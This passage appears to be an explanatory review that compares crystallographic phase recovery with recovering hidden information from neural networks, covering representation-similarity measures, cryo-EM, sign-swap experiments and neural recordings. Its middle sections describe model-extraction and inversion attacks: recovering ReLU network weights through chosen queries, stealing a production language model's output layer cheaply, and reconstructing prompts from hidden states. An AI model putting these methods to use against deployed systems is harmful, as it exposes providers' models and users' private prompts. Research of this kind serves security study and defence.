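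Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment*, tested how much these comparisons can miss. They trained some small networks to recognise handwritten digits, and trained others with an extra penalty that pushed each neuron to specialise in one digit. Both groups were about 98.5% accurate. The average RSA score was 0.958 among the ordinary networks and 0.961 between the specialised and ordinary ones, and the CKA score was 0.976 in both cases. But a measure of how the neurons group by what they respond to fell from 0.96 to 0.50. The specialised networks were also less accurate on heavily blurred images, at 28% compared with 32%. The two groups were not exact rotations of each other, so nearly equal Gram matrices can also hide differences that affect behaviour.

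Gram matrices can also differ when nothing important has changed. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth consider four ReLU neurons that respond to directions on a circle, with preferred directions spaced 90° apart. If the neurons prefer north, east, south and west, a stimulus at one of these directions activates only one neuron, and the inner product between the responses to north and east is 0. If all four preferences turn by 45°, each of these stimuli activates two neurons equally, and the same inner product becomes 0.5. A linear readout can recover the direction perfectly in both cases. Turning the preferences therefore changes the Gram matrix, unlike shifting all of a crystal's atoms together, which leaves every diffraction intensity unchanged.

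### Missing rotations in electron microscopy

Researchers using RSA or CKA have the activations and choose to discard the rotation. In cryo-electron microscopy, the experiment can leave rotations undetermined, and some mathematicians working on this problem have explicitly compared it to crystallography.

A microscopist freezes many copies of a molecule in a thin layer of ice and images them with an electron beam. Each image is a flat projection of the molecule from an unknown direction. The beam must be weak to avoid damaging the sample, so the images are extremely noisy. In 1980 Zvi Kam showed how to use these images without first working out the directions. If all directions are equally likely, one can compute an autocorrelation of the three-dimensional molecule from the average products of pairs of image values.

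Bhamre, Zhang and Singer (2014), in *Orthogonal Matrix Retrieval in Cryo-Electron Microscopy*, describe what this autocorrelation leaves out. They write the molecule's Fourier transform as a sum of spherical harmonics, which are standard wave patterns on a sphere. There are 2l + 1 patterns of degree l, and higher degrees describe finer angular detail. For each degree, a table A_l lists how much of each pattern is present at each distance from the centre. Kam's method gives the product

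C_l = A_l A_l*,

where the star means swapping rows and columns and taking complex conjugates. C_l is therefore the Gram matrix of the table's rows. It determines the table except for an unknown orthogonal matrix of size 2l + 1, and finding these matrices is the orthogonal matrix retrieval problem.

Rotating the whole molecule changes the tables of all degrees in a coordinated way, and the molecule is still the same. Choosing the orthogonal matrix for each degree independently would usually give the wrong molecule, much as choosing the phase of each diffraction spot independently would give the wrong crystal.

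Bhamre and colleagues note that in crystallography the orientation is known and the phases are missing, whereas microscope images contain phase information but their orientations are unknown. Kam's method turns the microscopy problem into one like the crystallography problem. Bhamre and colleagues think crystallography may be harder, because every Fourier coefficient has lost its own phase, while a single missing orthogonal matrix applies to all the distances at a given degree. With 50 distances, the table for degree 10 has 1,050 entries, but 210 numbers are enough to specify the missing matrix.

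They propose two ways to find the matrices. One, Orthogonal Extension, uses a similar molecule with a known structure, as crystallographers do in molecular replacement. The researcher finds any table F_l that gives the measured C_l, then rotates it to match the similar molecule's table as closely as possible. Finding this rotation is a standard calculation known as the orthogonal Procrustes problem.

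Suppose, in two dimensions, the measured product shows that two rows have length 1 and are at right angles. The simplest choice is (1, 0) and (0, 1). If the similar molecule has rows (1, 1) and (−1, 1), a 45° rotation matches them best and gives the estimate (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71). The estimate takes its lengths and angle from the experiment and its overall direction from the similar molecule.

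Orthogonal Replacement is used when no similar structure is available. The researcher takes images of two unknown molecules whose difference is known, such as a protein alone and the same protein with an antibody fragment of known structure attached. For each degree, the two unknown rotations must produce tables that differ by exactly the known difference. Bhamre and colleagues solve for both rotations together using semidefinite programming, a type of optimisation that computers can do efficiently.

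Zhang and Singer (2015), in *Disentangling Orthogonal Matrices*, prove that this works for generic noiseless data if the number of distances is at least one more than the size of the matrices. Solving the linear equations without requiring the matrices to be orthogonal takes twice as many distances as the size of the matrices. With 50 distances, the first method reaches degree 24 and the second only degree 12, so requiring orthogonality recovers much finer angular detail. They also prove that small errors in the data cause only small errors in the matrices.

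Bhamre and colleagues tested both methods on simulated images of a potassium channel, assuming they knew one of its two parts. Orthogonal Replacement gave the better reconstruction, helped by extra images of the other part. It also worked with 10,000 noisy images, and with 40,000 at a higher noise level. The channel's fourfold symmetry made the task easier by shrinking the unknown matrices.

In *Kam method for Cryo-EM particle reconstruction*, Xian (2018) writes that the analogy between Kam's method and phase retrieval "is not correct". Xian argues that phase retrieval cannot recover the overall phase and that it needs more measurements, whereas Kam's method has only the covariance matrix of the images. The first point seems minor, since Kam's method also leaves the molecule's overall rotation undetermined. The second applies when an experimenter can keep adding measurements, but a crystallographer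 with one set of intensities is similarly limited. Xian is right that a theorem about one problem does not automatically apply to the other, because the unknown in phase retrieval is a separate angle for each coefficient, while in Kam's method it is a matrix that mixes several coefficients.

*Autocorrelation analysis for cryo-EM with sparsity constraints* (2022) adapts methods from crystallographic phase retrieval to Kam's problem. It assumes that the molecule is sparse, which removes the ambiguity in the orthogonal matrices. The adapted methods have so far been demonstrated only on simulated data. *Two Datasets Are Better Than One* (2025) uses a second set of images to find the matrices. According to *Ab-initio cryo-EM reconstruction from moments of denoised images* (2026), researchers largely overlooked Kam's method for years because their datasets were too small to estimate the averages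 accurately.

### Swapping signs inside image classifiers

Yıldırım (2026), in *The Importance of Phase in Neural Representations*, tested how much signs and phases matter to a network by applying the 1981 image swap to activations inside four image classifiers. For each of 2,488 pairs of images from different classes, Yıldırım combined the magnitudes of one image's activations at a chosen layer with the signs or phases of the other's, let the network finish its computation, and recorded which image's class it predicted. For example, if the first image's activations are (3, −1) and the second's are (−2, −5), combining the first's magnitudes with the second's signs gives the hybrid (−3, −1).

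The form of the swap depended on the network. PRISM2D's activations are complex numbers, so each has a true phase. The activations of GFNet, ViT-B/16 and ResNet-50 are real numbers, whose only phase is a plus or minus sign. For these three networks, Yıldırım also computed Fourier transforms of the activations across the image and swapped the phases of the transforms. Chance accuracy was 1% because there were 100 classes.

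| Network | Predictions matching the sign or phase donor, last block | Accuracy on normal images |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 91% | about 93% |
| ResNet-50 | 88% | about 93% |
| PRISM2D | 76% | about 78% |
| GFNet | 75% | about 78% |

The swaps worked almost as often as the networks classify normal images correctly, so there was little room for higher rates. ViT followed the signs from its first block, while ResNet did so only in its last few blocks.

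The hybrid does not appear to be a near-copy of the sign donor's state in the later layers, because Yıldırım found that the correlation between different images' magnitudes stayed near 0.6, well below 1. Replacing each image's magnitudes with a batch average left accuracy near 78% in the matched networks and above 90% in ViT, while randomising the phases reduced it to about 2%. Yıldırım also kept the first image's magnitudes but took the phases from a third image. In a late layer of PRISM2D, 84% of predictions then matched the third image and only 3% matched the previous donor.

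The geometry of the swap probably explains part of the effect. Yıldırım shows that the cosine between the hybrid and the sign donor's state equals the cosine between the magnitudes of the two images' states, which tends to be high because magnitudes cannot be negative. If the activations were independent draws from a bell curve centred on zero, the hybrid would have a cosine of about 0.64 with the sign donor's state and about 0 with the magnitude donor's. A classifier that depends on the direction of the hidden state would then tend to assign the hybrid to the sign donor's class, whatever it had learned.

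But geometry cannot explain everything, because the same equality holds when the swap uses the Fourier phases of the original pixels, yet those predictions followed the phase donor only about 14% of the time. A cleaner test would resample the magnitudes while keeping this cosine fixed, which Yıldırım leaves for future work.

The experiment measures how much the signs matter but does not recover missing ones. Swapping the signs required knowing them, and Yıldırım had every activation in all four networks. The experiment resembles Srinivasan's combination of two known crystals more than the task of a crystallographer who has only intensities.

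The results for ResNet depended on where the activations were measured. Swapping signs after its ReLU operations had almost no effect, because every activation there is zero or positive. When Yıldırım swapped the signs just before the final ReLU of each block, the late blocks followed the swapped signs up to 88% of the time. Replacing each image's magnitudes with the average after the ReLU reduced accuracy almost to chance, whereas it did little harm in the other networks.

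This happens because a detector records the size of a structure factor but not its sign, whereas the activations after a ReLU show which sums were positive but not how far below zero the others were.

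## Recovering weights and hidden states from outputs or partial recordings

An investigator who can choose the inputs can avoid a ReLU's cut-off by trying inputs that make the neuron's weighted sum positive. With enough inputs, the outputs of many networks determine every weight, apart from a few changes that don't affect what the network computes, but less favourable access leaves more undetermined.

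### Networks whose outputs determine their weights

Mathematicians proved the first theorems of this kind in the early 1990s. In 1992 Héctor Sussmann proved one for networks with one hidden layer of tanh neurons (tanh is a smooth S-shaped curve from −1 to 1). If two such networks give the same output for every input, their weights can differ in only two ways. The neurons may be in a different order, and any neuron may have the signs of all its incoming and outgoing weights flipped. Flipping the signs doesn't change the output because tanh(−s) = −tanh(s), so 2 tanh(3x + 1) and −2 tanh(−3x − 1) are the same function.

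The theorem applies only if the network is minimal, meaning that no smaller network computes the same function. For example, a neuron with an outgoing weight of zero could have any incoming weights without changing the network's output.

In 1993 Francesca Albertini and Eduardo Sontag proved a similar result for recurrent networks, whose neurons feed back into one another over time. Charles Fefferman extended the idea to networks with many layers in 1994. *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Canales-Martínez, Chavez-Saab and colleagues, 2023) summarises his result as showing that perfect knowledge of a network's output determines the number and size of its layers as well as its weights. Both results exclude certain exceptional weights, much as Bendory and Edidin's conjecture about crystals excludes exceptional densities. Reordering neurons and flipping signs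 leave the network's output unchanged, just as sliding or reversing a crystal leaves its diffraction pattern unchanged.

ReLU networks have a slightly different set of harmless changes. The order of the neurons still doesn't matter, but flipping signs does, because ReLU(3) is 3 and ReLU(−3) is 0. Instead, one can multiply all the weights into a neuron by a positive number and divide the weights out of it by the same number.

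### Finding the weights of a ReLU network

The theorems show that the outputs determine the weights, but recovering the weights also requires a way to compute them. For ReLU networks, the method relies on kinks. As the input moves along a straight line, the output changes at a constant rate until a neuron switches on or off, when the rate changes abruptly.

Suppose a neuron computes ReLU(2x − y), and the network multiplies the result by 3 and adds it to the contributions of the other neurons. Where 2x − y is negative, the neuron adds nothing. Where it is positive, the neuron adds 6 to the output's slope in x and −3 to its slope in y. An investigator who measures the slopes on both sides of the kink, where 2x − y = 0, finds a difference of (6, −3). This is the neuron's incoming weights, (2, −1), multiplied by a factor the investigator doesn't know.

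The sign of the factor matters, though its size does not. A neuron that computed ReLU(y − 2x) instead would have slopes of (−6, 3) on one side of the kink and (0, 0) on the other, so the difference across the kink would again be (6, −3). Because ReLU(s) = s + ReLU(−s), the two versions have the same kink and differ only by a linear term, which other neurons could also have supplied. The investigator therefore has to find out separately which side of the kink is active.

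In 2020 Nicholas Carlini, Matthew Jagielski and Ilya Mironov recovered the weights of small networks in this way. The number of queries grew only polynomially with the size of the network, but in general their method had to try every combination of signs in a layer. A layer of 256 neurons has 2²⁵⁶ combinations, so they could handle only a few tens of neurons per layer beyond the first.

Canales-Martínez and colleagues removed this obstacle in 2023. Near a neuron's kink, a small change in the input reaches the output through that neuron if it is active, but the ReLU blocks the change if it is inactive. Other neurons also respond to the change, so the investigator compares the two sides of the kink at many inputs. On an image classifier with eight hidden layers of 256 neurons and about 1.2 million weights, this and two related techniques found all 2,048 signs in 32 minutes on a 256-core computer.

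The investigator must be able to choose the inputs. Canales-Martínez and colleagues contrast their 2023 result with a 1993 theorem for a fixed list of inputs and outputs. Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest proved that even deciding whether some three-neuron network fits such a list is NP-complete, so no known algorithm can do it efficiently in every case. The 2023 method also needs very precise outputs and a network that accepts any real numbers as inputs.

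By September 2026, researchers could extract trained image classifiers without seeing their numerical outputs. Ito, Miura and Todo (2026), in *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery*, used only the final labels, such as "dog" or "cat". Labels change only where the input crosses a boundary between two classes, so they looked for bends in these boundaries instead of kinks in the output. The extracted networks gave the same label as the originals on over 98% of 100,000 test inputs. However, these inputs were random numbers rather than pictures, and the networks had only four or six hidden layers of 16 neurons each. In a separate test of the sign-finding step on layers of 128 neurons, they correctly identified 506 of 510 signs.

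Rounding also limits how accurately weights can be recovered in practice. Abad, Carlet and colleagues point out in *Beyond Scalar Probes* (2026) that when one neuron switches, the slopes of all the network's outputs change together, and each change is a multiple of the same list of weights. Combining these changes gave better estimates of the weights than using a single output, particularly when the network computed with 32-bit numbers.

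### Signs of neurons and signs of reflections

Crystals also have a sign problem if every atom at position x has an identical partner at −x. The partners' sine contributions cancel, so every structure factor is a real number with a phase of either 0° (positive) or 180° (negative). With n unknown signs there are 2ⁿ combinations, as there are for a layer of n neurons.

The symmetric four-site cell with density (3, 1, 0, 1), for example, has structure factors 5, 3, 1 and 3. The first must be positive and the last must match the second, so two signs are unknown and there are four combinations. Two of these give the maps (3, 1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 3, 1), which are the same crystal shifted by two sites. The other two give (2.5, 1.5, −0.5, 1.5) and the same map shifted by two sites. All four fit the intensities perfectly, and the experimenter can reject the last two only by knowing that density cannot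 be negative.

The sign of a neuron is easier to find than the sign of a structure factor because the wrong sign makes the network's output wrong for some inputs. The investigator can look for such inputs and determine the signs without outside knowledge. Flipping the sign of a structure factor changes no intensity, so more measurements of the same kind would not help a crystallographer. The polynomial-time method for neurons therefore has no direct counterpart in crystallography, even though both problems start with 2ⁿ combinations of signs.

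### The last layer of a language model

The methods for ReLU networks do not work on commercial language models, for reasons that Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) list in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*. Language models accept tokens rather than arbitrary numbers, so an investigator cannot make tiny changes to the input. They also use other activation functions and more complicated layers, are far larger, and return outputs of limited precision.

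The last layer is an exception because it is linear. The model multiplies its final hidden state h by a table of weights W to get the logits. For any invertible table G,

logits = Wh = (WG⁻¹)(Gh),

so a model with output weights WG⁻¹ and hidden state Gh would have exactly the same logits. In the toy network from the first section, the hidden state (1, 0) gave logits of 2 and 0. An investigator who did not know the output weights could equally well suppose that the hidden state was (2, 0) and that the last layer simply copied it.

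The logits do reveal how many numbers the hidden state contains. A language model may have 100,000 possible tokens but a hidden state of only a few thousand numbers. If an investigator collects a list of logits for each of many prompts, the lists are at first independent of one another. Once there are as many lists as numbers in the hidden state, every further list is a weighted sum of the earlier ones. By counting the independent lists, Carlini and colleagues found that the hidden states of two OpenAI models, ada and babbage, contain 1,024 and 2,048 numbers. They also recovered both models' output weights, up to an unknown G, for under $20. OpenAI and Google have since changed their services to block the method or make it more expensive.

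An investigator can narrow down G further, because many models rescale the hidden state to a fixed length just before the last layer. In two dimensions, the hidden states would then lie on a circle and the logits on an ellipse. The investigator can look for a linear map that turns the ellipse back into a circle, but any rotation of that circle would fit equally well. Khilar (2026) confirmed this in *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* on a toy model with 64 hidden dimensions, where the recovered weights matched the true ones almost perfectly after a rotation. The investigator cannot find this rotation from the logits, because the earlier layers could have produced the rotated states, so the same ambiguity remains as with a Gram matrix.

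Probabilities are nearly as informative as logits. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues, 2025) uses the fact that the logarithm of the ratio of two probabilities equals the difference between their logits. If the hidden state has D numbers, the probabilities of D + 1 suitable tokens give D such differences, which determine the hidden state up to an invertible linear map. The toy network had only two tokens, which give one difference, so its probabilities could not distinguish the hidden states (1, 0) and (2, 1).

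The recovered states contain a lot of information about the text, even with the linear map unknown. Nazir and colleagues trained a second model to guess a hidden prompt from the states recovered over 64 output tokens. It exactly reproduced 51% of test prompts given to Llama 2 Chat, compared with 23% for the best earlier method based on probabilities. This worked despite the unknown map because the map stayed the same throughout the second model's training.

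Current methods cannot recover the layers below the last one. Khilar built a toy layer whose inputs have 64 dimensions but vary in only eight of them. Of the 2,048 weights applied to these inputs, 1,792 determine responses to directions that never occur, so changing them does not affect the output. Adding two neurons that always cancel each other also leaves the output unchanged, so the outputs do not determine the number of neurons. Nobody has measured how much of this ambiguity exists in a real language model, but better algorithms could not remove it.

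### From hidden states back to the text

An investigator who has a language model's weights and hidden states can ask whether the states determine the text that produced them. *Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that they do for almost every language model of the standard design. The function from prompts to final hidden states is injective, meaning that different prompts always give different states. The state at the last token alone is enough to distinguish any two prompts.

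In the proof, Nikolaou and colleagues treat the distance between the hidden states for two different prompts as a function of the model's weights. If every part of the model is analytic (a strong form of smoothness), this distance is either zero for all weights or zero only on a set that randomly chosen weights have probability zero of falling in. They rule out the first possibility by constructing weights that give the two prompts different hidden states. They then show that ordinary training steps cannot move randomly initialised weights into that set.

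The theorem therefore requires random starting weights and smooth activation functions, which excludes ReLU. It also gives no minimum distance between the states, so it does not establish whether recovery is stable under noise, a question that also arose for diffraction data. Experiments suggest the distances are large enough in practice. Nikolaou and colleagues found no identical states in about five billion comparisons between pairs of prompts. The closest pair in Llama-3.1-8B was 0.62 apart in the last layer and 0.001 apart in the first, which is still a thousand times their threshold for a collision.

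They also recovered the text from the hidden states at every position. The state at the first position depends only on the first token, so they can run the model on candidate tokens until one reproduces that state. The second state depends only on the first two tokens, so once the first is known, the same search finds the second. For a 20-token prompt to GPT-2, whose vocabulary has 50,257 tokens, this takes at most about a million trials, whereas there are about 10⁹⁴ possible prompts. By guiding the choice of candidates, they recovered all 100 test prompts exactly, in an average of 28 seconds each. There is still no efficient method that uses only the last state, although the theorem guarantees that this state is enough.

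Słowikowski and Majewski studied what makes the search hard in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (July 2026). Their method treats the unknown token as a point that can move continuously, adjusts it until the model's hidden state matches the recorded one, and then tests the nearest real tokens. Testing up to 2,000 candidates per position, it exactly recovered 66.9% of ten-token prompts to the smallest GPT-2 model. With up to 10,000 candidates and more adjustment steps, it recovered 97.5%. Most failures in the smaller search therefore came from stopping too early, rather than from different tokens matching the recorded state equally well.

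The hardest tokens to recover were common ones such as "the", "and" and the comma, which GPT-2 represents by vectors that lie close together. Rarer words were easier to recover, which increases the privacy risk because names and technical terms reveal more than common words do. In a direct comparison, Słowikowski and Majewski found that Nikolaou and colleagues' method was faster and recovered every prompt.

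Both studies needed the model's weights as well as its hidden states. With the weights, an investigator can compute the hidden states for any guessed text and compare them with the recorded ones, much as a crystallographer tests a proposed structure. But the recorded hidden states are complete, so the only difficulty is finding the matching text.

### Recording only some of the neurons

Neuroscientists rarely have the weights, and they usually record only some of a circuit's neurons. Arani, Triantafillou and Kording (2019), in *Reverse Engineering Neural Networks from Many Partial Recordings*, simulated this with artificial networks that recognise handwritten digits. They recorded random subsets of the neurons in a layer and trained a second network to predict the outputs. Recording about 20% of a layer gave nearly the same accuracy as recording all of it. Many small recordings of different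 subsets could partly substitute for one large recording.

These results depend on redundancy, which a circuit may not have. Suppose a circuit's state is a point moving anticlockwise round a circle, and two channels record its horizontal and vertical positions, which together determine the state. If the vertical channel fails, most horizontal positions fit two states, one on the upper half of the circle and one on the lower. *Identifying Neural Dynamics Using Nonlinear Interventional State Space Models* (2026) raises this problem for electrodes in the human brain, where the analysis has to leave out channels close to the site of electrical stimulation.

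Recording for longer can resolve the ambiguity. On the upper half of the circle the point moves left, and on the lower half it moves right, so two successive horizontal positions usually show which half it is on. Delay embedding generalises this idea by substituting a series of successive measurements for the missing ones. In 1981 Floris Takens proved that if a deterministic system's state has d dimensions, 2d + 1 successive values of a single typical measurement are enough to determine the state. Jaroslav Stark extended the theory in 1999 to systems driven from outside.

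The theorem assumes that the measurements are noiseless and that the unrecorded part of the system influences the recorded part. It recovers the state only up to a smooth change of coordinates. Crystallographers have no equivalent, because an ordinary crystal's structure does not change over time in a way that would reveal the phases.

### Accurate predictions from the wrong circuit

Even when the recorded neurons determine the full state, the investigator can be wrong about how the circuit works. Suppose an unrecorded neuron's activation falls by 10% at every step, and a recorded neuron copies that neuron's value from the previous step. The recording might be 100, 90, 81 and so on. A model in which the recorded neuron keeps 90% of its own activation at each step would predict this series perfectly, even though the real neuron has no connection to itself.

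The difference appears only if someone disturbs the recorded neuron. If they added 10 units of activation, all 10 would be gone at the next step in the real circuit, but 9 would remain in the model.

Qian, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2024), in *Partial observation can induce mechanistic mismatches in data-constrained models of neural dynamics*, found errors of this kind in larger simulated networks. They trained one recurrent network to reproduce the activity of some of the neurons in another. The trained network could have attractors (patterns of activity that a network settles into and holds) even though the original network worked differently. Neuroscientists often fit recurrent networks to recordings and analyse them as stand-ins for the brain, so they could wrongly conclude that the brain has these attractors.

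*An approximate line attractor in the hypothalamus encodes an aggressive state* bases its evidence on a model fitted to recordings from mice, and acknowledges that a definitive test requires disturbing the neurons. The same group later reported evidence from doing so in *Causal evidence of a line attractor encoding an affective state* (Vinograd, Nair and colleagues, 2024). A model fitted to partial recordings can therefore suggest the right mechanism, but a good fit does not establish it.

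Inferred circuits can be wrong even when every neuron is recorded. In *Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity*, Lueckmann, Jain and Januszewski (2026) simulated the part of a young zebrafish's brain that responds to moving patterns. They recorded all 36 units and used a language model to write and improve programs that predicted the activity. They trained the programs on three types of visual motion and tested them on a fourth.

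Predicting the circuit's activity required knowing what the fish saw. Without this visual input, even the circuit's true equations did worse than assuming the activity would stay at its recent average. With it, they were accurate to within rounding error.

The best program without any information about the wiring was almost ten times as accurate as standard forecasting methods on familiar types of motion. But it did poorly on the new type, and the wiring it inferred was wrong. As in the two-neuron example, it used connections among the recorded units to explain activity that came from an earlier stage. Lueckmann and colleagues then supplied a wiring diagram that listed only which connections existed. The error in the recovered connections fell more than thirtyfold, and the predictions for the new type of motion improved greatly. Some of this improvement came directly from the diagram, which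 ruled out the false connections, but the program still had to infer the signs and strengths.

The other 2026 study tested whether a model that recovers the hidden state also recovers the rules by which the state changes. In 1952 Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley explained the electrical signals of a squid's nerve fibre with equations for three hidden quantities, n, m and h, which control how easily ions cross the membrane. Zang, Hao and Cai (2026), in *Retracing Hodgkin and Huxley*, generated 2,600 simulated recordings from these equations and trained models on the current and voltage, withholding n, m and h until training was over. Each model used 15 milliseconds of recording to predict the next 20.

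The fastest of the three, m, gave the clearest result. Zang and colleagues scored the models by R², which is 1 for a perfect prediction and 0 for always guessing the average. When the experimenter controlled the voltage, the models' internal states and that voltage together predicted m with an R² of 0.992 to 0.994. But the average R² for m's rate of change was only 0.11 to 0.30, depending on model size. The check was sound, since coordinates derived from the true equations scored at least 0.97 on the same check.

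The high score for m is also less impressive than it looks, because the voltage alone gave an R² of 0.976. The rates were poor partly because m changes so fast. In the Hodgkin–Huxley equations, dividing the error in a hidden quantity by that quantity's response time gives the resulting error in its rate. An error of 0.01 causes a rate error of 0.002 per millisecond if the response time is 5 milliseconds, but 0.1 per millisecond if it is 0.1 milliseconds. Zang and colleagues found that further errors in the learned dynamics could add to this rate error or partly cancel it.

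### Missing neurons and missing reflections

The detector in a diffraction experiment may also fail to record some reflections. In the original four-site cell, with density (3, 1, 0, 0), leaving out the reflection h = 2 but keeping the correct phases for the others gives the map (2.5, 1.5, −0.5, 0.5). Every site is wrong by 0.5, but the two largest values are still at the two atoms. The experimenter also knows which reflection is missing, because the geometry of the crystal gives the full list.

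Neuroscientists usually don't know how many neurons they have missed or what those neurons do. *Latent computing by biological neural networks (2025)* finds that when the sample of recorded neurons is extremely sparse, the reconstructed dynamics can differ widely from the true dynamics, even if the investigator knows the true equations and the true weights of every recorded neuron.

A missing neuron, unlike a missing reflection, also affects how the others are interpreted. Each reflection's structure factor depends on the atoms and not on the other reflections, so the equations for the recorded reflections remain correct when one is absent. Neurons act on one another, so omitting one leaves the equations for the neurons it drives incomplete, and a fitting procedure may compensate with connections that do not exist.

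## Atoms and sparse features as constraints

Because the same atoms produce every reflection, only certain combinations of phases are possible. Direct methods estimate the phases from the measured amplitudes, using the facts that electron density is never negative and is concentrated in separate atoms. Herbert Hauptman and Jerome Karle won the 1985 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for developing these methods. Researchers who train sparse autoencoders make a comparable assumption about neural networks, that each hidden state is a combination of a few features, but this is much less well founded than the assumption about crystals.

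### What positive density implies

In 1948 David Harker and John Kasper showed that positive density alone can fix some signs in a symmetric crystal. Let U(h) be the structure factor divided by the total density, which is its largest possible value. U(h) is then an average of cosines, weighted by the density. If no weight is negative, the square of an average cannot exceed the average of the squares, so

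U(h)² ≤ ½ + ½U(2h).

If U(h) is 0.8, for example, U(2h) must be at least 0.28, so its sign is positive.

In the symmetric four-site cell with density (3, 1, 0, 1), U(1) is 0.6 and U(2) is either 0.2 or −0.2. The left side of the inequality is 0.36. The right side is 0.6 for the positive sign and 0.4 for the negative one, so the inequality allows both signs. J. Gillis noticed in 1948 that when both signs satisfied an inequality, one by a wide margin and the other only just, the sign with the wide margin was nearly always correct. Here too, the correct sign is the positive one. *Direct methods* (2006), a chapter of the International Tables, presents his observation as an early sign of what probability theory could add.

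### Sayre's equation

In 1952 David Sayre found an equation for crystals whose atoms are identical and do not overlap. Squaring the density of such a crystal leaves the atoms where they are. On the eight-site ring, where every site has a density of 0 or 1, squaring changes nothing at all. It also multiplies every ripple in the map by every other ripple, and the product of ripples k and h − k contributes to ripple h. The structure factors of the eight-site crystals must therefore satisfy

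F(h) = (1/8) Σ F(k) · F(h − k),

where the sum runs over all eight values of k. Real atoms are rounded peaks, which become narrower when squared. Because they all have the same known shape, a known correction for each reflection restores the equation.

Wrong phases can violate Sayre's equation. In the two-pair crystal, the reflection h = 4 has zero intensity. With the correct phases, the products on the right-hand side are 4, 4, −2, −2, −2, −2 and two zeros, which add up to 0. If every phase were zero, all the non-zero products would be positive and the equation would give F(4) = 2. The three-and-one crystal also satisfies the equation because its atoms are identical, so it cannot be used to distinguish the two crystals.

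### Triplets of phases

Sayre's equation contains too many unknown phases to solve directly, so direct methods begin with relationships among three reflections at a time. For reflections h, k and h + k, the triplet phase is

Φ = φ(h) + φ(k) − φ(h + k).

Sliding the crystal changes the three phases by angles proportional to h, k and h + k, and these changes cancel in Φ. In the two-pair crystal, the phases for h = 1, 2 and 3 are 90°, 0° and 90°, so Φ is 0°. Sliding the crystal back two sites changes them to 0°, 180° and 180°, and Φ is still 0°. Crystallographers call such a combination a structure invariant, and they can use it to look for relationships among the phases without first choosing an origin.

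When all three reflections are strong, Φ is probably close to 0°. If a reflection is strong, most atoms lie near the crests of its ripple. Wherever the crests of ripples h and k cross, a ripple h + k with phase φ(h) + φ(k) also has a crest. Atoms near the crests of the first two ripples are therefore near the crests of the third, so the third reflection has approximately that phase.

William Cochran worked out the probabilities in 1955. For atoms that are identical and randomly placed,

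P(Φ) = exp(κ cos Φ) / (2π I₀(κ)), with κ = 2|E₁E₂E₃| / √N.

N is the number of atoms in the cell. The three E's are normalised amplitudes, rescaled so that their average square is 1 at every resolution. I₀ is a modified Bessel function that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The expected value of cos Φ is I₁(κ)/I₀(κ), where I₁ is a related Bessel function. If κ is 0, every angle is equally likely, and a large κ concentrates the probability around 0°.

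Suppose all three normalised amplitudes are 2. This is already a favourable case, since in theory fewer than 2% of reflections from a crystal without a centre of symmetry are that strong. Then κ is 16/√N:

| Atoms in the cell | κ | Expected cos Φ | Chance that Φ is within 90° of zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.6 | 0.62 | 88% |
| 1,000 | 0.51 | 0.25 | 66% |
| 10,000 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 55% |

With 10,000 atoms, the triplet is only slightly more informative than a coin toss. This is the main reason direct methods work less well for large molecules.

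Heavy atoms make triplets more reliable. *Triplet relationships* (Giacovazzo, 2006) gives a version of Cochran's formula for unequal atoms, which replaces 1/√N with a ratio calculated from the atomic numbers. This ratio depends strongly on the heaviest atoms. For example, adding eight iron atoms to 1,000 nitrogen atoms makes the triplets as reliable as they would be in a crystal of about 690 equal atoms.

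Even a reliable estimate is only probable. In the two-pair crystal, the triplet 1 + 2 = 3 has a phase of 0° and the triplet 1 + 1 = 2 has a phase of 180°. In the three-and-one crystal, these values are swapped. The amplitudes in the two triplets have the same product, so assuming that triplet phases are near zero does not favor either crystal.

### From trial phases to a structure

Many triplets share the same reflection, and Karle and Hauptman's tangent formula combines them. For each pair of reflections k and h − k whose phases are already estimated, draw an arrow of length |E(k)E(h − k)| in the direction φ(k) + φ(h − k). The sum of the arrows points in the estimated direction of φ(h):

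tan φ(h) = Σ |E(k)E(h − k)| sin(φ(k) + φ(h − k)) / Σ |E(k)E(h − k)| cos(φ(k) + φ(h − k)).

If one arrow has length 4 and points at 30°, and another has length 2 and points at 90°, their sum points at about 49°. *An Introduction to Direct Methods* (1984), a pamphlet from the International Union of Crystallography, notes that the signs of the sine and cosine sums determine the angle's quadrant, which the tangent alone does not determine. The sum of the arrows has the same form as the right-hand side of Sayre's equation, but the tangent formula uses only its direction and keeps the measured amplitude.

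The formula needs some starting phases. The experimenter can choose a few freely, because this choice only fixes the origin and, where necessary, the handedness. These are rarely enough, so programs assign random values to the rest, or place atoms at random and calculate the phases from them. They refine each trial with the triplets, score the result and try again. *Ab initio phasing* (Sheldrick, Hauptman and colleagues, 2006) describes a run on a scorpion toxin with about 500 atoms in which 10 of 378 trials appeared to reach the solution.

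In many crystals, setting every phase to zero satisfies the tangent formula perfectly but is wrong. Every arrow then points at 0°, and so does their sum. Crystallographers call this the uranium-atom solution, and its map has a single enormous peak. Programs have to recognise it from other evidence, such as a poor fit between the data and a model built from the map's peaks.

Conventional direct methods routinely solve structures with up to about 100 independent non-hydrogen atoms. According to Sheldrick and colleagues, these methods have solved few unknown structures with more than 200 equal atoms. Programs that alternate between refining phases and picking out atoms raised the limit to about 2,000. The largest example Sheldrick and colleagues list is a protein with 2,024 atoms, eight of them iron.

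### Why the atoms must be separate

These methods also usually need data to a resolution of about 1.2 Å. Bonded carbon atoms are roughly 1.5 Å apart, so at much poorer resolution they merge and the map no longer consists of separate, identical peaks. The data also contain fewer reflections, so there are fewer strong triplets.

Whether direct methods work depends on the resolution relative to the spacing of the atoms. Crystallographers often replace the sulphur in a protein with selenium, then use direct methods to locate only the selenium atoms from small differences in intensity. Selenium atoms are rarely within 5 Å of each other, and Sheldrick and colleagues report that the method worked for one protein even with data cut off at 5 Å.

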